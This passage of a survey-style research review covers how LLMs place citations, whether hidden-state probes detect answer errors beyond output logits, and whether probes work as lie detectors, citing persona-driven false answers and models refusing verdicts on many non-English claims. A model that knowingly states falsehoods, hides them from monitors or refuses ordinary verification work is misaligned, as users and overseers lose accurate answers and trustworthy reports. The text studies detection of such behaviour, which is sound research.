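In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question appeared once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a distractor, an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the answer, the model could open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the difference between the logits of those two tokens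 and calculated

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" is the difference with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the difference with the distractor, and "patched" is the difference after copying.

Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, which favours a citation, and −2.0 in the corrupted run. Copying one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to −0.5. The score is 1.5 / 6.0, or 0.25, so this component restores a quarter of the behaviour. Copying its output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If that lowers the difference to 0.1, the score is 2.1 / 6.0, or 0.35, so 65% of the preference for citing is lost.

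The researchers found that many attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) and feed-forward blocks affect whether the model cites, and no single component controls it. Citation is easier to disrupt than to start. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

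One condition seems to be a matching name. A feed-forward block in the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is worded identically in both runs, changing the activation at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Components in layers 10 to 20 process the signal further, and later layers combine it at the end of the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow match between names.

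They then tried to correct the citations by scaling the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of a set of necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. Across the whole question set, scaling up produced more correct citations but also a few more unwanted ones, and a factor of 1.1 gave the best balance.

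The same components had a much weaker effect on HotpotQA, where each question requires several documents. A response counted as correctly cited only if it cited all the required documents and no others. The original model's citations were correct on 0.1% of 6,808 questions, and scaling the components by 1.2 raised the rate to 2.4%. Scaling by 1.3 raised the number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations from 4 to 124, or 1.8% of the questions. The scoring probably missed some good responses, such as those that wrote "from Document 1" instead of using a marker. Even so, intervening on these components is far from enough to make citations reliable when an answer needs several sources.

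### Reading and recall

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined the citation number itself. They treat attention blocks as the pathway for reading documents and feed-forward blocks as the pathway for recalling what the model learned in training. Their measure of recall, called parametric force, is the length of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the hidden state. A second score measures whether that vector points in the same direction as the one the attention block adds. A third measures how closely the citation matches the documents the model attends to, and a fourth measures how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt. They think attention to that token helps the model combine information.

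They tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on long reports that drew on up to 15 documents. A larger model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. Supported citations had higher parametric force in both models, contrary to the common view that bad citations come from relying too much on memory. When a citation was supported, the two vectors pointed in more similar directions in the 3-billion-parameter model, but in less similar directions in the best detector for the 8-billion-parameter model. The highest AUROC was 0.737, and about two thirds of that detector's warnings were false.

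Van Dort and Heuss compared runs with relevant and irrelevant documents to find out why a model starts a citation. Dassen and colleagues compared supported and unsupported citations, and their labels don't record whether the model used the source. If a model remembered a fact and then found a passage that agreed, the judge would label the citation supported. One would expect high parametric force in that case, so the finding can't show that supported citations are faithful.

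### What a separate citation mechanism implies

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a citation can come from a name-matching process that runs in parallel with the process that produces the answer. The answer could still come from the document rather than from memory, if one set of components copied "Kampala" from the document while another matched "Uganda" and added the marker. The patching score compares only a bracket with a full stop after the answer, so it doesn't show where "Kampala" came from. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't map the components that produce the answer.

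The components that help a model cite documents may not be completely separate from those that help it use them. Strengthening the citation components on HotpotQA raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

Abbas and colleagues tested the same Llama model on different questions, and it followed the edited passages in 84% of the cases where they could tell whether it had. A model can therefore take most of its answers from documents and still place its citations by matching names.

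The marker is poor evidence of where an answer came from for a separate reason. In the same experiment, Llama usually cited passages even when it answered from memory, doing so for 66 of 70 such answers and for 362 of 371 answers from passages. Answers from memory made up 15.9% of all answers and 15.4% of those with a citation, so an auditor could infer almost nothing about an answer's origin from seeing a citation.

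Whether such citations count as faithful depends on the definition. Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation placed by name matching is faithful if the document supports the answer and helped cause it, even if the model cited the right document by luck. Van Dort and Heuss set a stricter standard, under which the citation must appear only because the model used the document. To test this, researchers would need to trace both the answer and the citation and check whether the citation depends on the answer.

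### Which uses need which kind of citation

| Use | What the citation must do |
|---|---|
| Confirming a fact before repeating it | Support the claim |
| Finding references for a draft | Support the claim |
| Finding the passage that a model misread | Point to the source it used |
| Finding malicious instructions in a retrieved page | Point to the source it used |
| Deciding which answers to withdraw after a source is retracted | Point to the source it used |
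| Checking that advice reflects a particular patient's record | Both |

Support can be the wrong thing to look for when a model misreads a document and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, while a removal test can identify the sentence that caused the mistake.

When a model cites a patient's record for a recommended dose, the record should support the dose and the model should have used the record. Otherwise, the model could recommend the usual dose from memory and cite a record that happens to agree. The citation would look sound, but the model might recommend the same dose to a patient whose record ruled it out. Legal drafting can also require both support and use. Worledge and colleagues note that a lawyer needs sources showing that a generated document follows local law, and may also need to know which earlier documents the model borrowed from.

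Training models to give better answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared a model with three search agents that other teams had built from it by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan could have missed an improvement smaller than about seven percentage points, and they gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. They propose adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

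## Whether hidden states reveal more than the output probabilities

Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" and a probe on its hidden states scores the answer as false. One explanation is that the hidden states contain information that is missing from the logits, so an auditor needs the weights to find the error. Another is that the logits also contained this information, and it was lost only when the decoding rule selected one word. In that case, log-probabilities would be enough to find the error.

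### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues make the main case for hidden knowledge. Because a single written answer is poor evidence of what a model knows, they define knowledge by how the model scores many possible answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

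This is close to an AUROC calculated within one question. If K is 1, the model knows the fact fully.

K depends on how answers are scored. *External* scores use only token probabilities, such as the probability that the model generates the answer, or P(True), the probability it assigns to "True" when judging the answer. *Internal* scores can also use hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

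The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another model label every answer. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

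| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

K measures only the order of the scores. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. But every score is below 0.5, so a pass mark of 0.5 would reject the correct answers too.

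The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, which is equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of questions, although the model had never written it. Adding the answer by hand is unlikely to explain this result. The probe's correct training examples were answers that the model had produced by greedy decoding, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked the added one low.

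Resampling can't help when none of the samples is correct. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 samples the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the sets of samples that lacked it, the same method reached 32.0%.

### A model that always answers YES

In September 2026, Villuri and colleagues asked how much of this kind of gap requires internal access. They wrote out 30 logical structures on 20 topics each, giving 600 valid conclusions. They then changed one element of each, usually by negating a statement, to make 600 invalid ones. A model had to answer YES or NO to whether each conclusion followed from its premises.

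The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its margins still had an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

The model failed because every margin was positive, and a positive margin produces YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance Villuri and colleagues call the *threshold offset*. For example, if valid conclusions had margins near 3.5 and invalid ones near 2.5, the model would answer YES to all of them, but a threshold of 3 would separate them.

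The researchers fitted one threshold on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Answering YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. An auditor checking real answers rarely knows what share is right.

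Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC of the margins barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have moved the threshold more than they improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any change of threshold could have achieved.

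The team varied the wording, answer labels and option order for five models to test whether the offset explains differences between prompts. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while ranking quality changed much less. A threshold fitted for one prompt worked only partly for another, so an auditor would have to fit a new one whenever the prompt changed.

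Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When "B" stood for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 when the options were listed in one order. The model separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped the letters, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

### Misplaced threshold, concealment or absence

When a model's written answers carry no information, comparing its margin with a probe can indicate why.

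| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absence | Low | About as low | Neither |

Concealment here doesn't imply any intention to deceive. The margin depends on only one direction in the final hidden state, so information along other directions, or in earlier layers, may never affect it. Absence means only that a linear probe didn't detect the information, and a more complex probe might detect it.

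Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a misplaced threshold, but its hidden states also held some information that its output probabilities didn't reveal. The probe on those states outperformed the output margin by 0.076, an advantage that almost vanished in larger models.

| Model size | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
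| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The small amount of extra information in the hidden states can still be useful. A probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower on its written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as wrong. Of the remaining replies, 93.7% were correct. When restricted to the two permitted tokens, the larger model was correct 94.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the smaller model under the same restriction. Someone who compared a probe with only the written answers would have mistaken this formatting failure for hidden knowledge.

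Part of the probe's score also came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. A probe on the smallest model still had an AUROC of 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion kept a sentence's words but swapped two of its roles. The probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them in those cases.

The maze task, in which an ant makes moves on a grid, removes this problem because a false position looks exactly like a true one. On long paths, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the diagnosis was that the information was absent. On short paths, they scored 0.59 and 0.70. The short-path result is less favourable to the claim that most of the information is already in the logits, because the margin had less than half of the probe's advantage over chance, compared with more than four fifths on the logic problems.

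### When the answer itself gives the error away

Many studies of hidden knowledge train a probe to predict which of a model's own answers are right. Villuri and colleagues found that a text-only classifier using features such as length and completeness could beat the probe on such answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models usually failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions, which are easy to see in the text.

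The method of labeling answers as correct mattered as much as the baseline. A keyword rule marked 15.7% of answers correct, while two language models used as judges marked only 5.5% correct under the strict standard. The keyword rule depends on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects wording can predict its labels, even on new data, without detecting whether the answer is correct.

These objections apply less to Gekhman and colleagues' study. Its answers are short names, and K compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't score well by recognising easy questions. People also checked the labels.

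### Why the two studies reach different sizes of gap

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their logic problems support this. But their explanation, a misplaced threshold, can't account for the 40% gap in Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on the order of the scores and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. The comparable figure from the logic problems is the probe's lead over the margin, which is about 9% in relative terms for the smallest model. That is not far below the 14% for Llama but well below the 57% for Gemma.

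The choice of external score may explain some of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues used the probability of the single token "True", whereas Villuri and colleagues used the margin between two answers. Guo and colleagues found that, with Qwen3 models, comparing "True" with "False" ranked answers much better than using the probability of "True" alone. If Gemma behaves similarly, comparing its logits for "True" and "False" would have revealed part of its hidden knowledge.

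The tasks also differ. A model judging a supplied conclusion has to work out a single verdict, which should appear in the YES and NO logits. If it is instead asked who published an obscure record, it has to recall a name, and the logits for that name depend on many things besides whether the name is correct.

A third difference is what counts as output. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so the complete list of logits usually determines the final hidden state after its last rescaling. Someone with all the logits would lack only the information in earlier layers. Providers return values for far fewer tokens, often the top 20.

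*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) compares what probes can predict from a model's hidden states and from different numbers of its top logits. The researchers showed three models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a particular object. Probes on the hidden states could predict almost everything about the image. Probes on the top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", could predict mainly things that affected the answer, such as whether the researchers had blurred the image. With more logits, probes could also predict details missing from the question, such as a sphere's size and material when the question gave only its colour, and to some extent the properties of other objects.

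A probe that beats the margin between two tokens has outperformed a score that uses only a small part of the output. The comparison also favours the probe because researchers train it on labelled examples and usually leave the output score untrained. Training a second probe on all the logits that a provider returns would test more fairly whether an auditor needs the weights.

### Common misconceptions

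Probes have their clearest advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models correct and incorrect answers to these questions and compared several ways of telling the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The table shows each method's AUROC.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
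|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

This is probably because models are confident in popular errors and repeat them. Tan and colleagues collected self-consistent errors of this kind, and probes had a similar but smaller advantage on them.

The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. On three other datasets, covering science, common sense and fact checking, P(True) from Qwen2 7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier on the model's hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48 and the classifier 0.93. Cho and colleagues conclude that hidden states do better only on questions designed to mislead.

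Even on TruthfulQA, the gap may reflect more than knowledge. The original GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stores few facts, so a score of 0.80 suggests that the probe was partly detecting how corrections and misconceptions tend to differ in style. Answer length can't explain the score, since a classifier based on length scored only 0.54. A probe still scored 0.926 on paraphrases it hadn't seen, but a cautious tone could survive paraphrasing. The probe was also trained on hundreds of labelled TruthfulQA answers, while P(True) used none.

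Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on the other three datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. An auditor would therefore need varied labelled data to benefit from access to the weights.

There is some evidence that the models use what these probes detect. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2 7B while it answered TruthfulQA questions, and its error rate fell from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised it to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

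*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared probes with output scores on the same questions for three models. The best probe scored clearly higher than the output scores on Fanar 9B (0.734 against 0.597) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.794 against 0.642). The exception was Gemma 3 12B, where an uncertainty score calculated from the logits reached 0.790 and the best probe 0.733. On TriviaQA, the average token log-probability came within 0.04 of the best probe for every model.

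### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*. A model received a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and had to score its truth without looking anything up. The claims came from people, templates and several language models, and covered 25 languages. One detector came already trained. The team trained the other methods that needed training on claims from one dataset, PopQA, and used the other eight datasets to test how well the methods generalise.

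They also introduced a method called INTRA. For each layer, it averages the hidden states of all the claim's tokens using learned weights, and a linear classifier turns that average into a probability that the claim is true. INTRA then puts the probabilities from the middle third of the layers on a common scale and combines them in a weighted sum. Earlier probes usually relied on one layer and one token, and the best choice varied between datasets.

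| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC over three models |
|---|---|---|
| INTRA | Hidden states from many layers | 0.733 |
| Asking for a verdict in words | Text | 0.720 |
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 0.688 |
| SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method | Hidden states from one layer | 0.680 |
| Asking for a verdict in words, with web search | Text and retrieved evidence | 0.775 |
| Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict | Text from a larger model | 0.840 |

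The averages reported by Vazhentsev and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that methods based on logits often do worse than those based on internal representations. INTRA, which uses internal representations, beat every score based on token probabilities, but an ordinary probe did no better than the simplest of these scores, the probability of the claim's text. INTRA's lead over asking the model in words was only 0.013, and on Phi-4-mini three older probes beat it.

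The results vary by dataset, so a study that tested only one of the following datasets could have supported either side of the dispute. On PopQA, where the test claims resembled the training claims, INTRA scored 0.893 with Llama 3.1 8B, and sequence probability scored 0.782. On claims extracted from long texts about well-known subjects, INTRA scored 0.664, below sequence probability at 0.699. The mass-mean probe scored 0.999 on the sentences about cities for which Marks and Tegmark had designed it, but only 0.574 on the claims from long texts.

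Speed and language also affect the choice. Asking the model for a verdict took about 250 milliseconds per claim, while INTRA took about 56. The models also refused to give a verdict, or responded similarly, for up to 58% of claims that weren't in English. But if a web search or a stronger model is available, either gives better verdicts than the first model's hidden states.

None of these scores shows where a model's apparent knowledge came from. *LUMOS* points out that studies of outputs and studies of hidden states rarely check what the model saw in training. Without that check, a high score could come from a fact the model learned or from a pattern in how true claims are worded.

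### Combining several signals

If token probabilities and hidden states contain different information, using both should work better than either. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested this with a detector called BEATRICE. It combines four families of signal from a single run of the model:

- hidden states from one layer
- statistics of the token probabilities, such as entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens
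- the size and effect of what each attention and feed-forward block adds to the hidden state
- how attention is distributed between the passage, the question and the answer

The researchers trained one small neural network for each of the 15 possible combinations of these families. They then built the detector by repeatedly adding the network that most improved results on validation data. They did this once for answers from memory and once for answers given after the model had received passages. The second detector could also use readings from before the model received the passages.

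The researchers trained BEATRICE on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to questions that require several facts. The table compares it with their detector that uses only hidden states, both on new questions of the same type and on three datasets not used in training.

| Test questions | From memory: hidden states | From memory: BEATRICE | With passages: hidden states | With passages: BEATRICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
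| Same type as training | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| PopQA | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.948 |
| Natural Questions | 0.793 | 0.814 | 0.878 | 0.894 |
| TriviaQA | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.910 | 0.929 |

Combining signals helped everywhere, but only by 0.005 to 0.021. The gain was small even though each of the weaker signals correctly judged a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector misjudged. The weaker signals also make more errors than the detector, and there is no way to tell in advance which signal to trust. They changed the detector's verdict mainly when the rest of the evidence was almost evenly balanced.

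Adding token probabilities to a detector that already uses hidden states helps little. The gains were largest on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where a detector trained on other questions most needs improvement.

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on text alone. On answers from memory to questions like those in training, a fine-tuned text model scored 0.831, almost the same as BEATRICE. The gap was wider on new datasets such as PopQA, where the text model scored 0.849. As in the logic experiments, a detector can get much of what it learns on familiar questions from the answer's text, and access to internal states matters more when the questions change.

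A sampling method that measures agreement between repeated answers scored highest in one case, reaching 0.921 on TriviaQA without passages. The model answers 71% of these questions correctly, so its repeated answers tend to agree when they are right. In a repeat of the study with Gemma 4, the sampling method did no better than chance on most datasets, because that model often repeated the same refusal or short wrong answer. BEATRICE scored highest in five of the eight comparisons using Gemma 4 and was within 0.014 of the best method in the other three.

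A detector that works before and after retrieval can also control when a system searches for evidence. In a system built on BEATRICE, the model first answers from memory, and the program searches only if the answer's score is below 0.6. It then scores the new answer and may search again, up to four times. Asked which gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel, the model first answered "Moonstone" and scored 0.57. After receiving a passage, it answered "Diamond" and scored 0.90. On average, this system gave more answers that were exactly correct than the other retrieval controllers tested, and it generated fewer than four answers per question.

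### When the supplied passage is wrong

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model has a passage to copy from. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to contain plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers to each question with no passage, with the correct passage and with the altered one.

The study focused mainly on questions that a model usually answered correctly on its own and incorrectly when given the altered passage. Uncertainty on these questions stayed low and often fell, even though the passage contradicted what the model had learned. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the US president was, with a logit of 31 for the first token and a margin of about 5 over the next-highest token. When given a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model repeated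 that name, and the first token's logit rose to 45 and its margin to 13.

The example holds for both raw logits and margins, but the wider result depends on a measure that treats larger raw logits as stronger evidence. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, so a fall in this measure doesn't always mean the token probabilities became more extreme. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of probes with output scores used other datasets, so it doesn't show that a probe would have detected the misled answers.

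The BEATRICE experiments come closer to testing this. When token probabilities changed the verdict of one of its networks, the new verdict was right 75% of the time for answers from memory but only 58% for answers given with passages. On Natural Questions, the passages reduced the model's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and 45% of its wrong answers appeared word for word in the passage.

Internal signals can fail in the same way. The attention signal favoured answers that appeared in the passage, whether or not they were true. When it changed the verdict on a wrong answer that appeared in the passage, the new verdict was right 11% of the time on questions like those in training, and never on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. Attention in this case measures the passage's support for an answer, so using it to judge correctness repeats the passage's mistakes.

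On Natural Questions with passages, hidden states alone scored 0.878, while semantic entropy scored 0.561, close to guessing. But a small classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.833 using only word frequencies in the question, passage and answer. Most of the advantage over semantic entropy therefore did not require access to the model's weights or log-probabilities.

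## Whether probes detect falsehood or something correlated with it

Several research groups present their probes as lie detectors. This is a stronger claim than that a probe ranks right answers above wrong ones, because a lie detector has to respond to a mismatch between a statement and a belief. Critics object that it's unclear what would establish a model's belief, and that a probe may respond to something that was only correlated with truth in its training data.

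### What fixes a model's belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe on the last layer classified 82.6% of ordinary scientific statements correctly but only 40.8% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Training it on the original versions of the test sentences and on negated sentences about companies raised its accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 52.6%.

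More data may not solve the problem, because researchers can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. The probe might detect that a sentence is true and commonly believed, or that it sounds like a textbook. Replacing labels with a coherence rule doesn't help, because properties other than truth can satisfy the rule too. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained contrast-consistent search on sentences and their negations, the last-layer probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035. The probe satisfied the rule almost perfectly by detecting negation, but its accuracy was 55%.

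Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief, because it can decode information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a man predicts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man gets all his information from his uncle, but his predictions aren't what the uncle believes, and the uncle buys shares based on his own forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore require that the model use the decoded information for it to count as a belief.

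Smith and colleagues instead hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. People can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements.

Smith and colleagues give examples of prompts that seem to change a model's beliefs. In one, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Prompts from the MASK benchmark had a different effect. One casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and Gemini's reply included stage directions, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing after such prompts, it almost always gave its real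 identity again. Labelling both kinds of reply as lies would mean testing a lie detector on a mix of apparent belief changes and role-play.

### Default belief and knowing falsehood

Researchers have responded by defining lying in ways they can test. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's *default belief* as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check for it by asking a question five times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They count any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if the user asked the model to play someone who would say it. They chose this definition because a false statement can harm users whatever led the model to make it.

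Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a *knowing falsehood* as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

- The text before the reply contains clear evidence of the fact, such as the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact when researchers remove the pressure to deny it and change as little else as possible.
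- The model does well on training data that it could predict only by learning the fact.

The falsehood is *contextual* when the first kind of evidence is available, and anyone with the transcript can label it. Otherwise it is *introspective*, because the label depends on which model wrote the reply.

These definitions make labelling possible, but they settle the question about role-play by assumption. If a model plays a conspiracy theorist, a probe that tracks the character's beliefs would fail a test based on default belief, although it might be correctly detecting what the model treats as true in that context. Smith and colleagues add that fictional text arguably isn't false.

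### True and false answers under one persona prompt

In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes from earlier work follow the model's default belief or the persona's, using Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They wrote 15 personas who reject established facts. Five are contemporary (a flat-earther, for example), five fictional (a Harry Potter wizard) and five historical (a medieval physician). The prompts describe the persona without telling the model how to answer. For each of 1,486 questions, every model gave a true answer as the assistant and a false one in character. The first author checked all 8,916 responses by hand.

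The team ran eight earlier probes on these responses, one of them in two versions. All were linear and differed mainly in their training data. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, six of the nine versions scored AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting which prompt was used.

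The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, a test they call *shared-persona prefill*. One probe, applied to the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", scored 0.328 on this test, down from 0.901. It scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so inserting text that the model hadn't written in that context doesn't by itself explain the drop. The score of a probe trained on true and false answers to identical prompts barely changed (0.906 to 0.901), probably because it couldn't have learned to rely on the prompt.

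### Truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under the persona prompt, the true answer is also less likely and follows the prompt less closely. To find out which properties had caused the probes' errors, the team built three more test sets, in each of which truth conflicts with one other property.

The *likelihood* set uses a game that awards points for false answers. After many rounds, the model gives the false answer to the last question a higher probability than the true one in every example. Normally the true answer is more probable, as it was in 83% of pairs when each persona response was scored under its own prompt.

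In the *persona belief* set, the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so both 42 and 13 follow the instructions, but only 13 matches her belief.

Each prompt in the *compliance* set contains a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer with a single whole number in square brackets. The probe scores two replies to each prompt.

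| Reply | Correct sum | Required format |
|---|---|---|
| (13) | Yes | No |
| [11] | No | Yes |

When the prompt requires square brackets, a probe that detects truth gives the correct answer "(13)" a higher score than "[11]", and a probe that detects obedience does the opposite. Other prompts require round brackets, and their replies are "[13]" and "(11)", so scoring one bracket shape higher doesn't help. A probe that detects obedience has an AUROC close to 0 on this set. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC here but lower it on ordinary questions, where correct answers usually follow instructions too.

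The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
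| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
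| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The only earlier probe that passed the compliance test ranked answers backwards on two of the others, so its 0.956 is hardly a success.

The new probe is trained on the chat version's true and false statements plus *forced-opposite* questions, which make up a third of its training data. One of these prompts tells the model to answer "No" to any question and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data label "Yes" as honest, although "No" follows the instruction and has over 99% of the two answers' combined probability. A probe that relied on whether an answer follows the prompt's instruction would therefore get every forced-opposite question wrong.

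The perfect scores on the three sets were expected, because the team designed the training data to produce them. The persona result is better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. But the three properties don't account for every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three sets but 0.171 with both answers under the persona prompt, so something else must have caused that failure. The new probe also has weak spots, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 with both answers under the wizard's prompt.

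### Truth and the prescribed answer

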